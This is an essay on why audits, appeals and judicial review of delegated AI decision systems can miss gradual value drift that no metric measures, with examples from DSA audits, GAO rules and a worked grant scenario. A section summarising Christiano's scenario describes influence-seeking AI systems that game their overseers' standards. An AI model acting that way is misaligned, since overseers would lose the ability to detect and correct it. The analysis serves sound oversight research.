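# Why audits only catch divergence on the metrics they were designed to check

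## Delegated decisions, value drift and the checks on them

Governments and companies now let AI systems make decisions that clerks, doctors and caseworkers used to make, such as whether to pay a claim, approve a treatment or flag someone for investigation. Three older checks apply to these decisions. Auditors examine how an organisation makes them, people who lose out can appeal, and courts can strike down a public decision that breaks the law. All three test decisions against written standards. A system could keep meeting those standards while its decisions slowly stop reflecting what people care about, so an organisation could pass audits for years even as it serves people worse and worse.

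### Decision systems

A *decision system* is an AI model or agent, together with its instructions and data, to which an organisation has delegated a class of decisions. (An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps on its own.) The definition includes the instructions and data because changing either can change the decisions, even when the model stays the same.

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, is a recent example. On 1 January 2026 it began using WISeR, an AI program that screens certain services ordered by doctors in six states before Medicare approves or pays for them. According to *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion column in The Contrarian that is hostile to the scheme, the program's contractors are paid from the savings that denials produce.

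A 2023 California law requires agencies to disclose each year the automated systems that "assist or replace human discretionary decisions" with a legal or similarly significant effect. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) reports that the state named six in June 2026, including software that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend and software that judges whether unemployment claims are fraudulent. A year earlier the state had reported none, although its prison service had used one of the six, a risk-scoring tool called COMPAS, for at least a decade.

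Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that picks which claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, deserve a closer look. The department says staff will always decide the cases themselves (IBTimes UK, *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*), so it has delegated the choice of whom to review but kept the decision about the money. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) is mostly about individuals who consult chatbots, but it warns that in supervised systems generally, human reviewers who are short of time or have many cases may simply endorse whatever option the machine puts forward. If they do, the organisation has in practice delegated the decision too, even if its official process still assigns it to staff.

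### Value drift

*Value drift* is a change over time in what a system's decisions favour, away from what the people it serves would endorse. The term applies whether or not the model has goals or wishes of its own. For example, a system's values have drifted if it gives less weight to a claimant's illness this year than last, and the people it serves would object if they knew.

Ordinary maintenance could cause value drift. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno observe that language models carry values their users never chose, which come from training and the developer's design decisions. An organisation that switches to a newer model may therefore adopt somewhat different values without noticing. Revised instructions or prolonged tuning towards a target can have the same effect.

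Drift differs from error, and Michigan's MiDAS system is an example of error. It accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud, and an audit found that 93 percent of its flags were wrong, according to The Contrarian. An auditor could count these mistakes because the people wrongly flagged had not committed fraud by the state's own definition.

Value drift also differs from lawbreaking. *Beware of Government by AI*, by Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, describes two schemes that did enormous harm and broke the law. Australia's Robodebt scheme pursued 433,000 welfare recipients for A$1.7 billion in supposed debts between 2015 and 2019, and a Royal Commission later found it "neither fair nor legal". A Dutch system that treated dual nationality as a sign of risk wrongly accused roughly 35,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. In a pure case of drift, nobody gets a fact wrong or breaks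 a rule. A conscientious official could lawfully have made each decision, and the problem lies in the pattern the decisions form together.

Drift can also occur without deliberate concealment, in which a system behaves well under examination so that it can behave differently later. A drifting system may leave complete and accurate records, and someone who knew what to look for could find the change in them.

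The scandals that critics of automated government usually cite are errors or breaches of law. Clear public examples of pure drift are much harder to find. Such a shortage is equally likely whether the checks miss drift or drift seldom happens, so it isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

### Audit, appeal and judicial review

In an audit, an auditor compares what an organisation does with a stated standard, called a *criterion*. Auditors of decision systems often judge whether the criterion is met by using a *metric*, a number computed from decisions, such as the share of payments that went to the wrong person or the gap in approval rates between two groups. Where the thing people value is hard to measure, the metric relies on a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in its place. If the organisation's conduct falls short of the criterion, the auditor reports a *finding*.

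An *appeal* is a request by an affected person that another body decide the case again. That body reviews one file and determines what the rules entitle that person to. In the United States, the Constitution guarantees a right to a hearing in some areas. For example, the Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that the government must give welfare recipients notice and an evidentiary hearing before it cuts off their benefits.

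*Judicial review* is a court's examination of whether a public decision was lawful, not whether it was the best one. Judges rely heavily on the administrative record, the file of evidence and reasons behind the decision, and software can shape that file. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) discusses eCAT, a tool that disability examiners for the US Social Security Administration must use to work through claims. If such a tool blocks a lawful line of reasoning, the record does not show the omission, and the court has no reason to ask about it.

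### The argument in premises

1. Audits, appeals and judicial review each compare decisions with a stated standard.
2. Stated standards cover only part of what people value in those decisions.
3. A decision system can hold the covered part steady while the rest moves.
4. So a decision system can drift and still pass every check.

The conclusion describes what can happen. For instance, an office that pays hardship grants might stay just as fast and accurate while its system turned away more of the people who aren't counted in any metric. The conclusion doesn't estimate how often this happens, and it leaves out everyone who may complain without citing a standard, such as journalists, legislators and unhappy employees.

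Changes to ordinary software can alter outcomes while the written standard stays the same. Talbert reports that the Social Security Administration once reconfigured its eCAT software so that examiners could no longer inadvertently use a particular rule to direct a decision. The agency did not amend the regulation itself. The change was deliberate and perhaps sensible, so it is not an example of drift, but comparing the regulation before and after would not have revealed it.

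### Proxies that come apart

The idea that a measure can stay high while the thing it stands for gets worse is much older than AI. Its best-known statement in AI safety is *What failure looks like* by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), which begins by distinguishing goals that can be pursued by trial and error from goals that cannot. A campaigner can learn to win a person's vote by trying out messages and seeing which ones work, but this will not teach the campaigner how to help that person work out whether the candidate would bring about the society they want. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing reported crimes and preventing crime, and between raising someone's reported life satisfaction and helping them live well.

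On this account, machine learning widens the gap because it can search a vast number of strategies for the one that scores best. Institutions try to steer that search with proxies, but under enough optimization pressure the proxies stop matching what people wanted. A police force that aims to reduce complaints and make the public feel safer will eventually do both by suppressing complaints and hiding its failures.

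At first, people notice the damage and repair it by improving the proxies or banning the worst abuses. Christiano expects these repairs to fail eventually. The systems become too complex for unaided human reasoning to fix, so fixing them is also left to trial and error against another measurable objective. Meanwhile people really are getting richer, and informed observers disagree in good faith about whether things are going well. There "may not be any discrete point where consensus recognizes" the failure. This is a particular problem for auditors, who must identify a shortfall at some date to report a finding. They may never be able to do so if the divergence is slow and affects something unmeasured.

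The second half of Christiano's post describes systems that seek influence and perform well because good performance earns it. Such a system would game any standard its overseers applied, so it is a case of concealment. Christiano concedes that the boundary is blurry, since a proxy that has broken down completely looks much like a system that never pursued the proxy. The post is a scenario without data. It does not discuss audits, so applying it to them is an inference.

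The economist Robin Hanson raised a serious objection to Christiano's scenario in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019). He treats it as a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose knowledge and actions it cannot fully observe. The agent can then extract "agency rents", gains beyond what the job would otherwise pay. Hanson accepts that rents and failures may grow roughly in step with the value of the work. But as he understands it, Christiano's scenario requires them to grow so much faster that people end up catastrophically worse off, and he finds no support for that in the very large literature on principal-agent problems. Models in that literature typically assume perfectly rational agents and still yield modest losses. Hanson gives the example of a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers. He thinks it is far from obvious that the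 child does worse as the advisers get cleverer, and that anyone who thinks AI is different should have to argue for it.

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, put the objection to Christiano, who replied that the scenario doesn't require enormous rents. He argued that AI systems could collect ordinary rents and accumulate influence over time. People might become richer in absolute terms while their share of control over the future shrinks. Economists' models measure what an agent extracts on the job but don't cover what it later does with the proceeds. Carlier and Davidson also doubt that the models transfer to AI. After an extensive search, which included asking contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. They conclude that the literature gives little evidence either way.

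The reply answers the charge that Christiano contradicts economics, but it doesn't show that the scenario is likely. The exchange matters less for audits than it first appears to, because Hanson disputes the size of the harm, and drift could go undetected yet fall well short of catastrophe. Hanson also lists hidden actions and noisy information about outcomes among the things that make agents hard to manage, and both would make auditing difficult too.

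### The people inside the process

Written standards were incomplete long before AI, yet many institutions that worked under them served people tolerably well. One explanation, from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), is that people keep economies, cultures and states roughly in line with human interests in two ways. They do so explicitly when they vote, boycott, strike and choose what to buy. They also do so implicitly, because these systems need human labour and thought to function. This implicit influence is easy to overlook because it has always been present. For example, officials use discretion in applying laws that may be rigid as written, and soldiers and police can refuse an order.

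If AI takes over that work, both routes weaken. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI systems will act on any existing harmful incentives more effectively than people did, that trouble in one part of society will spread to others, and that humans could end up unable to influence outcomes that matter to them. Oversight boards might still exist but no longer control much. The system as a whole can drift even when each AI correctly follows its own local specification.

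This suggests that formal audits were never the only check on bad decisions. A caseworker who saw that a rule would produce a cruel result could look for a lawful way round it, without any auditor needing a criterion for cruelty. Aged care in Australia is a recent example of removing that discretion. Since November 2025, a mandatory tool has set funding levels from data that human assessors collect. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that many people who sought reassessment because their health had worsened were given less support, and that assessors could not override the result. A Senate inquiry heard of 834 requests for internal review. The tool may use only fixed rules and no AI, but it still removes the assessors' discretion. The Senate has passed a bill to restore their judgement, while another Australian bill would let computers make "evaluative determinations"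 about disability support, which expressly include exercising a discretion. The United Arab Emirates has gone further, announcing in April 2026 that half its government services would run on agentic AI within two years.

The evidence for the implicit route is mostly historical analogy. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which need their citizens' taxes less and tend to be less accountable to those citizens. They also acknowledge that systems staffed entirely by humans have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide. Officials can use discretion to show mercy or to act on prejudice, so how much protection is lost by removing it will depend a good deal on the office.

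### Where the premises are open to dispute

Hardly anyone would claim that stated standards capture everything people value. People disagree about how much the omitted values matter and whether they can change independently of the stated ones.

Perhaps unmeasured values can't drift far, because they are often linked to things people do measure, and a large shift in one may show up in the other. People can also notice absurd results without a metric, and they have thrown out such results from new optimisers before. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a December 2019 reply to Christiano, describes how the mathematician George Dantzig, who invented a powerful optimisation method in the 1940s, later used it to plan his own meals. The computer's first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods and got 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more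 rounds he gave up and ate a common-sense diet.

Dantzig, however, could check the menu before he ate. A decision system issues thousands of decisions that take effect immediately, and any one of them may look ordinary. The precedent is good evidence that people catch grotesque failures, but much weaker evidence that they would catch a gradual tilt spread across many cases.

The argument also assumes that every check compares decisions only with stated standards, which may not hold. Some legal standards, such as reasonableness, are loose enough to admit considerations that nobody wrote down, and a person deciding an appeal afresh may use judgement that isn't in the rules. An auditor may notice something troubling that no criterion covers, but whether they can report it as a finding depends on how strictly the profession requires a criterion first.

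## How an audit finding is made, and whether it needs a stated norm

Auditors of government programmes in many countries follow the Yellow Book, a rulebook published by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress. The current edition, *Government Auditing Standards 2024 Revision* (2024), covers performance audits that begin on or after 15 December 2025. A performance audit assesses how well a programme works, while a financial audit checks whether its accounts are right. National audit offices use the same rules as very small local ones, such as that of Deschutes County (2024) in Oregon, whose two auditors both work on every audit.

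### The four elements of a finding

In the Yellow Book, GAO tells auditors to build a finding from four elements, as far as the audit's purpose requires them. The *criterion* is the required or desired state, and the *condition* is the situation the auditors find. The *cause* is what explains the difference between the two, and the *effect* is the result of that difference.

Suppose an office pays emergency grants to people who can't afford rent or heating, and uses a decision system to handle the applications. Under the office's written policy, an applicant whose form lacks a document gets a letter and fourteen days to send the document before any refusal. Auditors draw 200 refusals at random and find that the office sent no letter in 38 of them. They trace the gap to a change in the system's instructions in March, which made it treat an unreadable scan as a failed application instead of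 a missing document. The auditors contact the 38 applicants and learn that 25 qualified for a grant they never received.

The criterion here is the policy on letters, and the condition is 38 refusals without a letter. The cause is the change in March, and the effect is that 25 people went without money they were due. A manager who reads this knows what went wrong, why it happened, how much it mattered and what to fix.

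Without the policy, the auditors could still report that 38 refused applicants got no letter and that letters became rarer after March, but they couldn't call this a shortfall, because they would have no standard for how many letters should have been sent. They also couldn't report a cause or an effect, since GAO defines both by the difference between condition and criterion, though the change in March would still explain why letters became rarer.

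Most readers will still feel that something went wrong, because they apply their own criterion that people who qualify for help should get it. The auditors could do the same by citing the rules on who qualifies. That would not work in a harder case, where none of the 38 strictly qualified but the office had used its discretion in earlier years to pay people like them. Nobody would then have broken a policy or lost anything they were entitled to, which is how value drift would look in an audit file.

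### Where criteria come from

GAO accepts many kinds of criteria, including laws, contracts, the organisation's own policies, expert opinions, the performance of comparable bodies and the programme's own performance in earlier periods. GAO's *Conducting the Engagement*, a web version of part of the same rules, also allows auditors to add their own criteria when they assess performance, and it counts a programme's unintended effects among its outcomes.

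In the harder case, auditors at the grants office could use the office's past record as the criterion and report that it now pays fewer people in a certain situation than it used to. But they would first have to suspect that this group mattered. Their criteria must also fit the audit's objectives, which are the questions it sets out to answer. GAO lets auditors adjust those objectives as they work, but warns that they may not be able to if a statute or legislature has set them.

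Accountancy firms that audit something other than financial statements often use an international standard called ISAE 3000. It comes from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). IAASB's *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information*, to give the standard its full title, lists five traits of "suitable criteria":

- **Relevance:** they produce information that helps the intended users of the report make decisions.
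- **Completeness:** they leave out nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect those decisions.
- **Reliability:** different practitioners who apply them in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results.
- **Neutrality:** they produce information free from bias.
- **Understandability:** the intended users can understand the result.

The standard also rules out "vague descriptions of expectations" and judgements of an individual's experiences.

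The completeness test covers an unmeasured value only if it matters to the audit's intended users. If an office measures only speed and accuracy, but those users care about who gets refused, the criteria are incomplete and the firm should reject them. But the intended users may be managers or a regulator, and what matters to a refused applicant may never enter their decisions. The standard also allows a firm that has suitable criteria for only part of a subject to audit that part alone. A conscientious firm can therefore deal with a missing criterion by narrowing the audit, though it may then need to state in its report that the audit doesn't cover the whole subject.

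The IAASB tells firms to consider who selected the criteria and how much room for bias there is in applying them. It considers an engagement more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended users helped choose the criteria.

### Vague duties in the first Digital Services Act audits

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) has created something close to a natural experiment on what auditors do when a norm is vague. It requires the largest online platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor at least once a year to check that they comply with the law. These audits are good evidence because the platforms publish the reports and several auditors have applied the same duties, although choosing which video to show someone is unlike ruling on a benefit claim. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026), which examined the reports on nineteen platforms and search engines,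 explains that people had called for verification because they doubted platforms' self-reported data.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares four first-round audit reports published in late 2024. Two accountancy firms had done the audits, EY for YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG for TikTok. The researchers chose three duties that no one could verify from documents alone, and recorded for each platform what the auditors checked, what evidence they cited and what they concluded.

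| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Checked that the options existed and were easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence for the whole period |
| Show no adverts based on profiling to users known "with reasonable certainty" to be minors | Reported that the platform sorted minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no method or figures | Took "reasonable certainty" to mean the age the user had stated | Gave no opinion on the broader duty to protect minors, because the European Commission was already investigating |
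| Target no adverts by profiling people on sensitive data such as health or politics | Checked that advertisers could pick only from a list of permitted options | Noted that contracts made the data controller responsible for the data in a campaign | Tested that the platform blocked adverts containing banned keywords |

The auditors measured different things under the same legal phrase, "reasonable certainty", so one system could pass under one reading and fail under another. For example, a thirteen-year-old might sign up as a twenty-year-old. If the phrase refers to the stated age, the platform may treat this child as an adult and still comply, even if its own software could guess the child's real age. If it refers to how accurately the platform sorts users by age, treating the child as an adult counts as an error.

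Solarova and colleagues conclude that the verdicts may reflect the auditors' methods more than any difference in how well the platforms comply. Their comparison can't prove this, since no two auditors tested the same platform. They also worked from the public versions of the reports, and confidential annexes may contain the missing methods and figures. But the auditors said they had followed ISAE 3000, which requires criteria that different practitioners can apply consistently, and the variation in their methods is hard to reconcile with that requirement. Even within EY's own audits, there were two quite different measures of whether users could control their recommendations.

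It is also odd that TikTok got negative conclusions where KPMG admitted that it could not establish something, while the other platforms got positive ones on questions that were about as hard to verify. If this pattern is general, a client looks worse when its auditor is frank about the limits of the evidence.

Auditors and platforms supplied the missing definitions. The DSA sets no evidential thresholds, and the Commission's rules for the audits ask only for evidence that is relevant, sufficient and reliable. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), a review of most of the first-round reports, found that auditors seemed reluctant to interpret the law and that platforms had defined some of the benchmarks for compliance. Using a platform's own benchmarks partly defeats the purpose of checking what it says about itself. Even for the fairly concrete duty to let users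 declare when a post is commercial, the DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* found that reports on eight platforms varied widely in how they documented compliance.

ISAE 3000 helps explain how such vague phrases get into an audit. The standard excludes vague expectations but treats criteria prescribed by law as suitable unless something indicates otherwise. A firm can therefore accept "reasonable certainty" because it is in the statute, and someone then has to make it measurable.

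### The second round

The second full round of audit reports appeared in late 2025. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026) counts 19 platforms with negative opinions, one with a fully positive opinion (the adult site Stripchat) and one with a positive opinion plus comments (Snapchat). In the first round, every report except Wikipedia's had included negative conclusions. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* found that content moderation duties drew the most negative opinions in the second round.

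These totals show that auditors report many shortfalls, but not whether two auditors would now measure the same duty in the same way. In 2025 the Commission issued guidelines on protecting minors that stress the dangers of manipulative design, so auditors of that duty have more guidance than they had in the first round.

Events at X, formerly Twitter, suggest that an auditor can lose a client by interpreting the law more strictly. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was more critical than its peers. It reported unfavourable findings even on duties that the Commission was investigating, whereas KPMG had declined to give an opinion on such duties in its audit of TikTok. X then hired a different firm, BDO. The DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) presents the switch as a substitute for implementing FTI's recommendations. One case can't establish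 a trend, but when the law is vague and the client picks the auditor, a firm has a commercial reason to choose the more lenient interpretation.

### Whether a finding needs a norm at all

The claim that audits depend on norms can mean that auditors need a norm to report a finding, that the norm must exist before they start looking, or that someone must put it into words. If auditors need a norm only by the time they report, they can examine decisions with an open mind, notice something troubling and work out afterwards what is wrong with it. They are bound to miss drift that nobody foresaw only if the norm has to exist before they look, or has to be written down before they can use it.

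It is hard to dispute that a reported finding needs some kind of norm. In *AI auditing*, a survey that includes 341 academic studies, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) define an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target "via an evaluation of articulated expectations", with accountability as its aim. They reason that nobody can judge a system without comparing its behaviour with what people expect of it. These expectations can be as loose as a list of ethical principles or as tight as a numerical threshold.

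One of GAO's rules seems to contradict this. If the objective is only to establish the current state of a programme, auditors may report the condition without the other elements, and GAO still treats the finding as complete. Under the definition used here, that is a description, because it doesn't conclude that anything fell short. It could still be useful. Auditors could report that the grants office now pays fewer people with irregular incomes than it did two years ago, and legislators could supply the norm by deciding whether they mind. But auditors can't describe everything about a programme, so somebody would have to think to ask about irregular incomes.

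### Whether the norm must come before the inspection

Some definitions assume that the standard exists before the audit begins. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes audits as typically testing compliance with "predefined standards", regulations or ethical guidelines. ISAE 3000 makes suitable criteria a precondition of the engagement, so a firm has to determine whether the criteria are suitable before it accepts the work. By contrast, in the process Birhane and colleagues describe, auditors first discover what harm to look for, perhaps from the people it affects, then identify the standard, and finally measure the system's performance.

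Fairness is one reason to fix norms in advance. An organisation can reasonably complain if it learns what it should have done only when it reads that it failed, and the complaint is more serious where a finding can lead to punishment. DSA audit reports go to the Commission, which can use them to start enforcement. However, fair notice restricts penalties more than findings. Auditors could report a shortfall against a norm they have only just worked out, explain that it is new, and ask the organisation to meet it from then on. Even ISAE 3000 doesn't require the criteria to be public beforehand. They must be available to the report's users, and setting them out clearly in the report is enough.

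Preset norms also guard against fishing. Ten thousand decisions contain so many patterns that an auditor who can pick the norm afterwards will nearly always find one that looks bad. Auditors could borrow a standard method from research and draw up the norm from one batch of cases, then test it on another batch that they had not yet seen.

Common-law courts have long worked out norms after seeing a case. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a woman in Scotland said she had fallen ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a decomposed snail in it. A friend had bought the drink, so she had no contract with anyone, and the law gave her no clear claim against the manufacturer. The House of Lords held that manufacturers owe a duty of care to the people who consume their products, and judges built much of the modern law of negligence on that decision. Auditors can also work out a norm after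 seeing a case, but they lack a judge's authority to bind the parties to it, so the organisation can reply that they made it up.

Teachers face a similar problem when they mark essays. The education researcher D. Royce Sadler argued in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (2009) that marking schemes which split a judgement into separate criteria can distort the grade. An experienced marker may find an essay mediocre even though it scores well on every listed criterion, or outstanding even though it scores modestly on each. In earlier work Sadler had distinguished *manifest* criteria, which markers have in mind from the start, from *latent* ones, which come to mind only when something unusual in the work makes them relevant. No marking scheme can list all the latent criteria, because there are too many and most are irrelevant to most essays.

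Sadler's account fits an auditor who reads a strange refusal and realises that it is cruel, but it fits drift less well. A marker can see the whole essay, whereas drift may be invisible in any single decision, so reading one file may not bring the latent criterion to mind. The auditor would have to see many decisions together, arranged so that the change stood out.

In a study in Bangladesh, researchers arrived at a norm by comparing cases. Rahman, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *Data Patching*, interviewed 41 people who had had trouble using one institution's document or record at another. The researchers first labelled the specific problems, such as a qualification that the second institution would not treat as equivalent. They saw a common pattern, which they named *cross-institutional data devaluation*, only when they compared cases from schools, hospitals, banks and land offices. Often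 both institutions had followed their own rules, but the record had become worthless when it moved from one to the other. Rahman and colleagues argue that auditing each institution alone could pass both and miss the failure, although they did not conduct such audits.

Their work doesn't show that people can investigate without expectations, because they began with a broad one. They recruited only people who had run into difficulty, so they must have thought from the start that a valid record ought to be usable elsewhere. They reached a precise norm later. Auditors could also start with a broad expectation and settle on a precise norm later, and GAO's rules allow it. Audits under ISAE 3000 therefore compare decisions with standards set in advance because the profession chose to work that way, not because auditing requires it.

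### Whether the norm must be put into words

The rules on *abuse* in GAO's Yellow Book come closest to letting auditors report a wrong that no specific rule describes. They define abuse as behaviour that is deficient or improper compared with what a prudent person would consider reasonable and necessary business practice in the circumstances. Abuse is separate from fraud and from breaches of laws, regulations and contracts.

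The current edition does not require auditors to carry out specific procedures to detect abuse in a performance audit, because GAO regards judgements about abuse as subjective. Auditors who become aware of abuse "may consider whether and how to communicate such matters". GAO's examples are officials who create unneeded overtime, send staff on personal errands or use their position for private gain. A decision system that slowly becomes less generous to people with irregular incomes is very different from these, and a prudent manager might well call it reasonable business practice.

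The prudent-person test is a norm stated before the inspection, but its wording alone settles very little. An auditor has to judge how it applies to each case, and two sensible people may judge differently.

The same is true when auditors use expert opinion as a criterion, as GAO allows. An experienced caseworker might read fifty refusals and pick a dozen that a humane office would not have made, yet be unable to state the rule behind the choice. Psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about how far to trust intuition, agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that people develop reliable intuitions when their environment is regular enough to learn from and they get plenty of practice with feedback. Caseworkers get the practice, but they may seldom hear what happened to the people they refused. An audit office could check their judgement by giving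 the same files to several caseworkers separately. If they largely picked the same dozen, the office could give their opinion weight even without a rule.

Consistency is the main practical argument for written norms. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), which drew on ten interviews and a survey of 152 people involved in AI auditing or related work, recommended mandatory independent audits against clearly defined standards. Without such standards, it warned, it is hard to verify what people mean when they say a system has been audited. The DSA reports support this. But even a detailed standard may not produce the audits its drafters wanted. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of software that interprets DNA evidence, explores how a standard's design can lend credibility to audits that arguably comply with it but don't achieve its purpose. Researchers have made a similar complaint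 about New York's mandatory audits of hiring software.

The philosopher Miranda Fricker gives a deeper reason for putting norms into words in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). She describes *hermeneutical injustice*, in which people can't understand a harm they suffer or explain it to others because their society lacks the concept for it. This tends to happen to groups that have had little say in shaping shared ideas. One of her main examples is Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s after a professor repeatedly harassed her. When Wood applied for unemployment insurance, she had no name for what had happened, so she said she had quit for personal reasons, and the office rejected her claim. She later met other women with similar stories, and together they settled on the term "sexual harassment".

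An auditor who reviewed that rejection at the time would probably have found a complete file and a correct decision, because Wood's stated reason did not satisfy the office's rule about acceptable reasons for leaving a job. Fricker's account therefore supports the claim that a norm must be put into words before it can change what an institution officially recognises, but not the idea that the words must come before the inspection. The women knew that something was wrong before they could name it, and they found the name by comparing their experiences.

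Auditors could talk to refused applicants and compare their files to look for harms not covered by any criterion. Firms that work under ISAE 3000 have less room to do this. They can use an applicant's story as evidence on a criterion they have already accepted, but they cannot treat a judgement of one person's experience as a criterion in itself.

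## What a fixed set of metrics cannot see

Whatever criteria auditors choose, they usually test a large decision system with a few metrics computed from thousands of decisions. Very different patterns of decisions can produce the same metrics. Simple algebra shows how far decisions can drift without changing the metrics, and work in economics, computer science and philosophy helps explain when such drift is likely.

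### A city's hardship grants

Suppose a city's AI agent awards 5,000 hardship grants a year, and 10,000 eligible people apply. Half the applicants are in group A and half are in group B. Within each group, half the cases are simple, with one employer and a full set of documents, and half are complex, with irregular earnings or a recent separation. This gives four types of case, or *cells*, of 2,500 applicants each.

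At first the agent approves 50 percent of the applications in every cell. Two years later it approves 90 percent of the simple cases and 10 percent of the complex ones.

| Cell | Applicants | Grants at first | Grants two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, simple | 2,500 | 1,250 | 2,250 |
| Group A, complex | 2,500 | 1,250 | 250 |
| Group B, simple | 2,500 | 1,250 | 2,250 |
| Group B, complex | 2,500 | 1,250 | 250 |
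| Total | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The city's auditor uses three metrics: the overall approval rate, the gap in approval rates between the two groups, and the number of grants to ineligible people. In both years, the overall rate is 50 percent and each group receives 2,500 grants, so the gap is zero. The agent never pays anyone who is ineligible. The auditor would report the same results in both years, although people with complex cases now get 500 grants instead of 2,500.

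The agent has broken no rule, since the city can't afford to pay everyone who is eligible and every grant went to someone who was. Whether this is value drift depends on whether the people the agent serves would endorse the change, which an auditor looking only at the three metrics has no reason to ask. They might welcome it if simple cases involved more urgent need, but would probably object if complex cases did.

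### Unseen directions

Four approval rates, listed in the order of the table, describe the agent's behaviour. They start as (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and become (0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1). The overall rate is their average, and the gap is the average of the first two minus the average of the last two. Both are *linear* statistics, meaning each is a weighted sum of the rates with fixed weights.

If the overall rate and the gap both stay the same, each group's own rate must stay the same too. Within each group, a fall for complex cases must then offset any rise for simple cases. The two metrics fix only two linear combinations of the four rates, so two quantities can still vary, namely how far each group's grants shift between simple and complex cases. The count of ineligible awards doesn't reveal these shifts, because it depends on applicants outside the table.

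The city's agent favoured simple cases in both groups, and the audit missed it. The audit would also have missed an agent that favoured simple cases in group A and complex cases in group B. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives a similar example, in which a population is split evenly and independently by race and sex, and a classifier accepts only black men and white women. It accepts half of each sex and half of each race, but rejects every black woman. If the city's auditor added a metric that compared simple with complex cases, it would reveal the agent's actual shift but not one that favoured simple cases in one group and complex cases in the other.

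Such patterns also arise without anyone designing them. Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard machine learning methods to real data. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that common techniques for making classifiers fair often equalise results for individual groups but leave substantial gaps for combinations of groups.

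Real case files contain far more than two attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 cells, so 20 linear statistics leave at least 1,004 directions in which approval rates can change undetected, and more if some of the statistics overlap. Many of these changes may be harmless or even improvements, and their size is limited because approval rates can't go below zero or above 100 percent.

Some nonlinear statistics can also detect changes that linear ones miss. In the city, the largest gap between any two cells, a single number that draws on every cell, would have risen from zero to 80 percentage points. It would still miss other changes, such as two cells swapping their rates, and it can be calculated only if someone has recorded whether each case is simple or complex. Kearns and colleagues allow for this problem in their model, where the auditor may not even know that some of the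 attributes behind a decision exist.

An auditor could try to examine every cell, but 10,000 applicants spread over 1,024 cells leave about ten in each, too few to measure any one rate well. Larger, overlapping groups are more manageable because, as Kearns and colleagues point out, the number of cases an auditor needs grows with the number of attributes, not with the much larger number of groups those attributes define. Computation is the harder part. They prove that finding unfairly treated groups is as hard as a learning problem that is not expected to have a fast method that works in every case. Ordinary machine learning methods may still work in practice, and theirs did on a dataset with 18 protected attributes. They also warn against demanding equal treatment for every conceivable group, because a critic can always define a group afterwards as exactly the people the system got wrong.

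A determined analyst can therefore search the recorded attributes quite thoroughly. An audit with a short, fixed list of metrics doesn't include such a search, and no search can cover an attribute that nobody recorded.

### Why drift may favour the unseen directions

Random drift would usually change the metrics a little. With four cells and two independent linear statistics, on average half of a random change (measured by its squared length) lies in directions the auditor can see. With 1,024 cells and 20 statistics, the share is about 2 percent. Ordinary year-to-year variation could easily hide so small a share, but a large enough drift would show.

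Organisations, however, try to keep their metrics from getting worse. Suppose the city's engineers test every update to the agent and reject any that worsens an audited metric. The remaining updates leave those metrics alone, so the changes that build up over the years are mostly in directions the metrics don't measure, even if nobody intends this.

Incentives can push attention even more strongly toward what is measured. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), by the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom, models a worker who divides limited attention among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. It begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In the model, the critics are right when the tasks compete for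 a teacher's attention, because rewarding one then draws attention away from the others.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's starkest result concerns a builder who remodels a home. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not whether the builder is courteous and attends to detail. They assume that the job is worthless if the builder completely neglects the unmeasured side. They also assume that the builder will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and doesn't mind how it is divided. Any bonus for punctuality then leads the builder to put all their effort into punctuality, which makes the job worthless. The owner therefore does best to pay a fixed fee, even if the builder doesn't mind financial risk.

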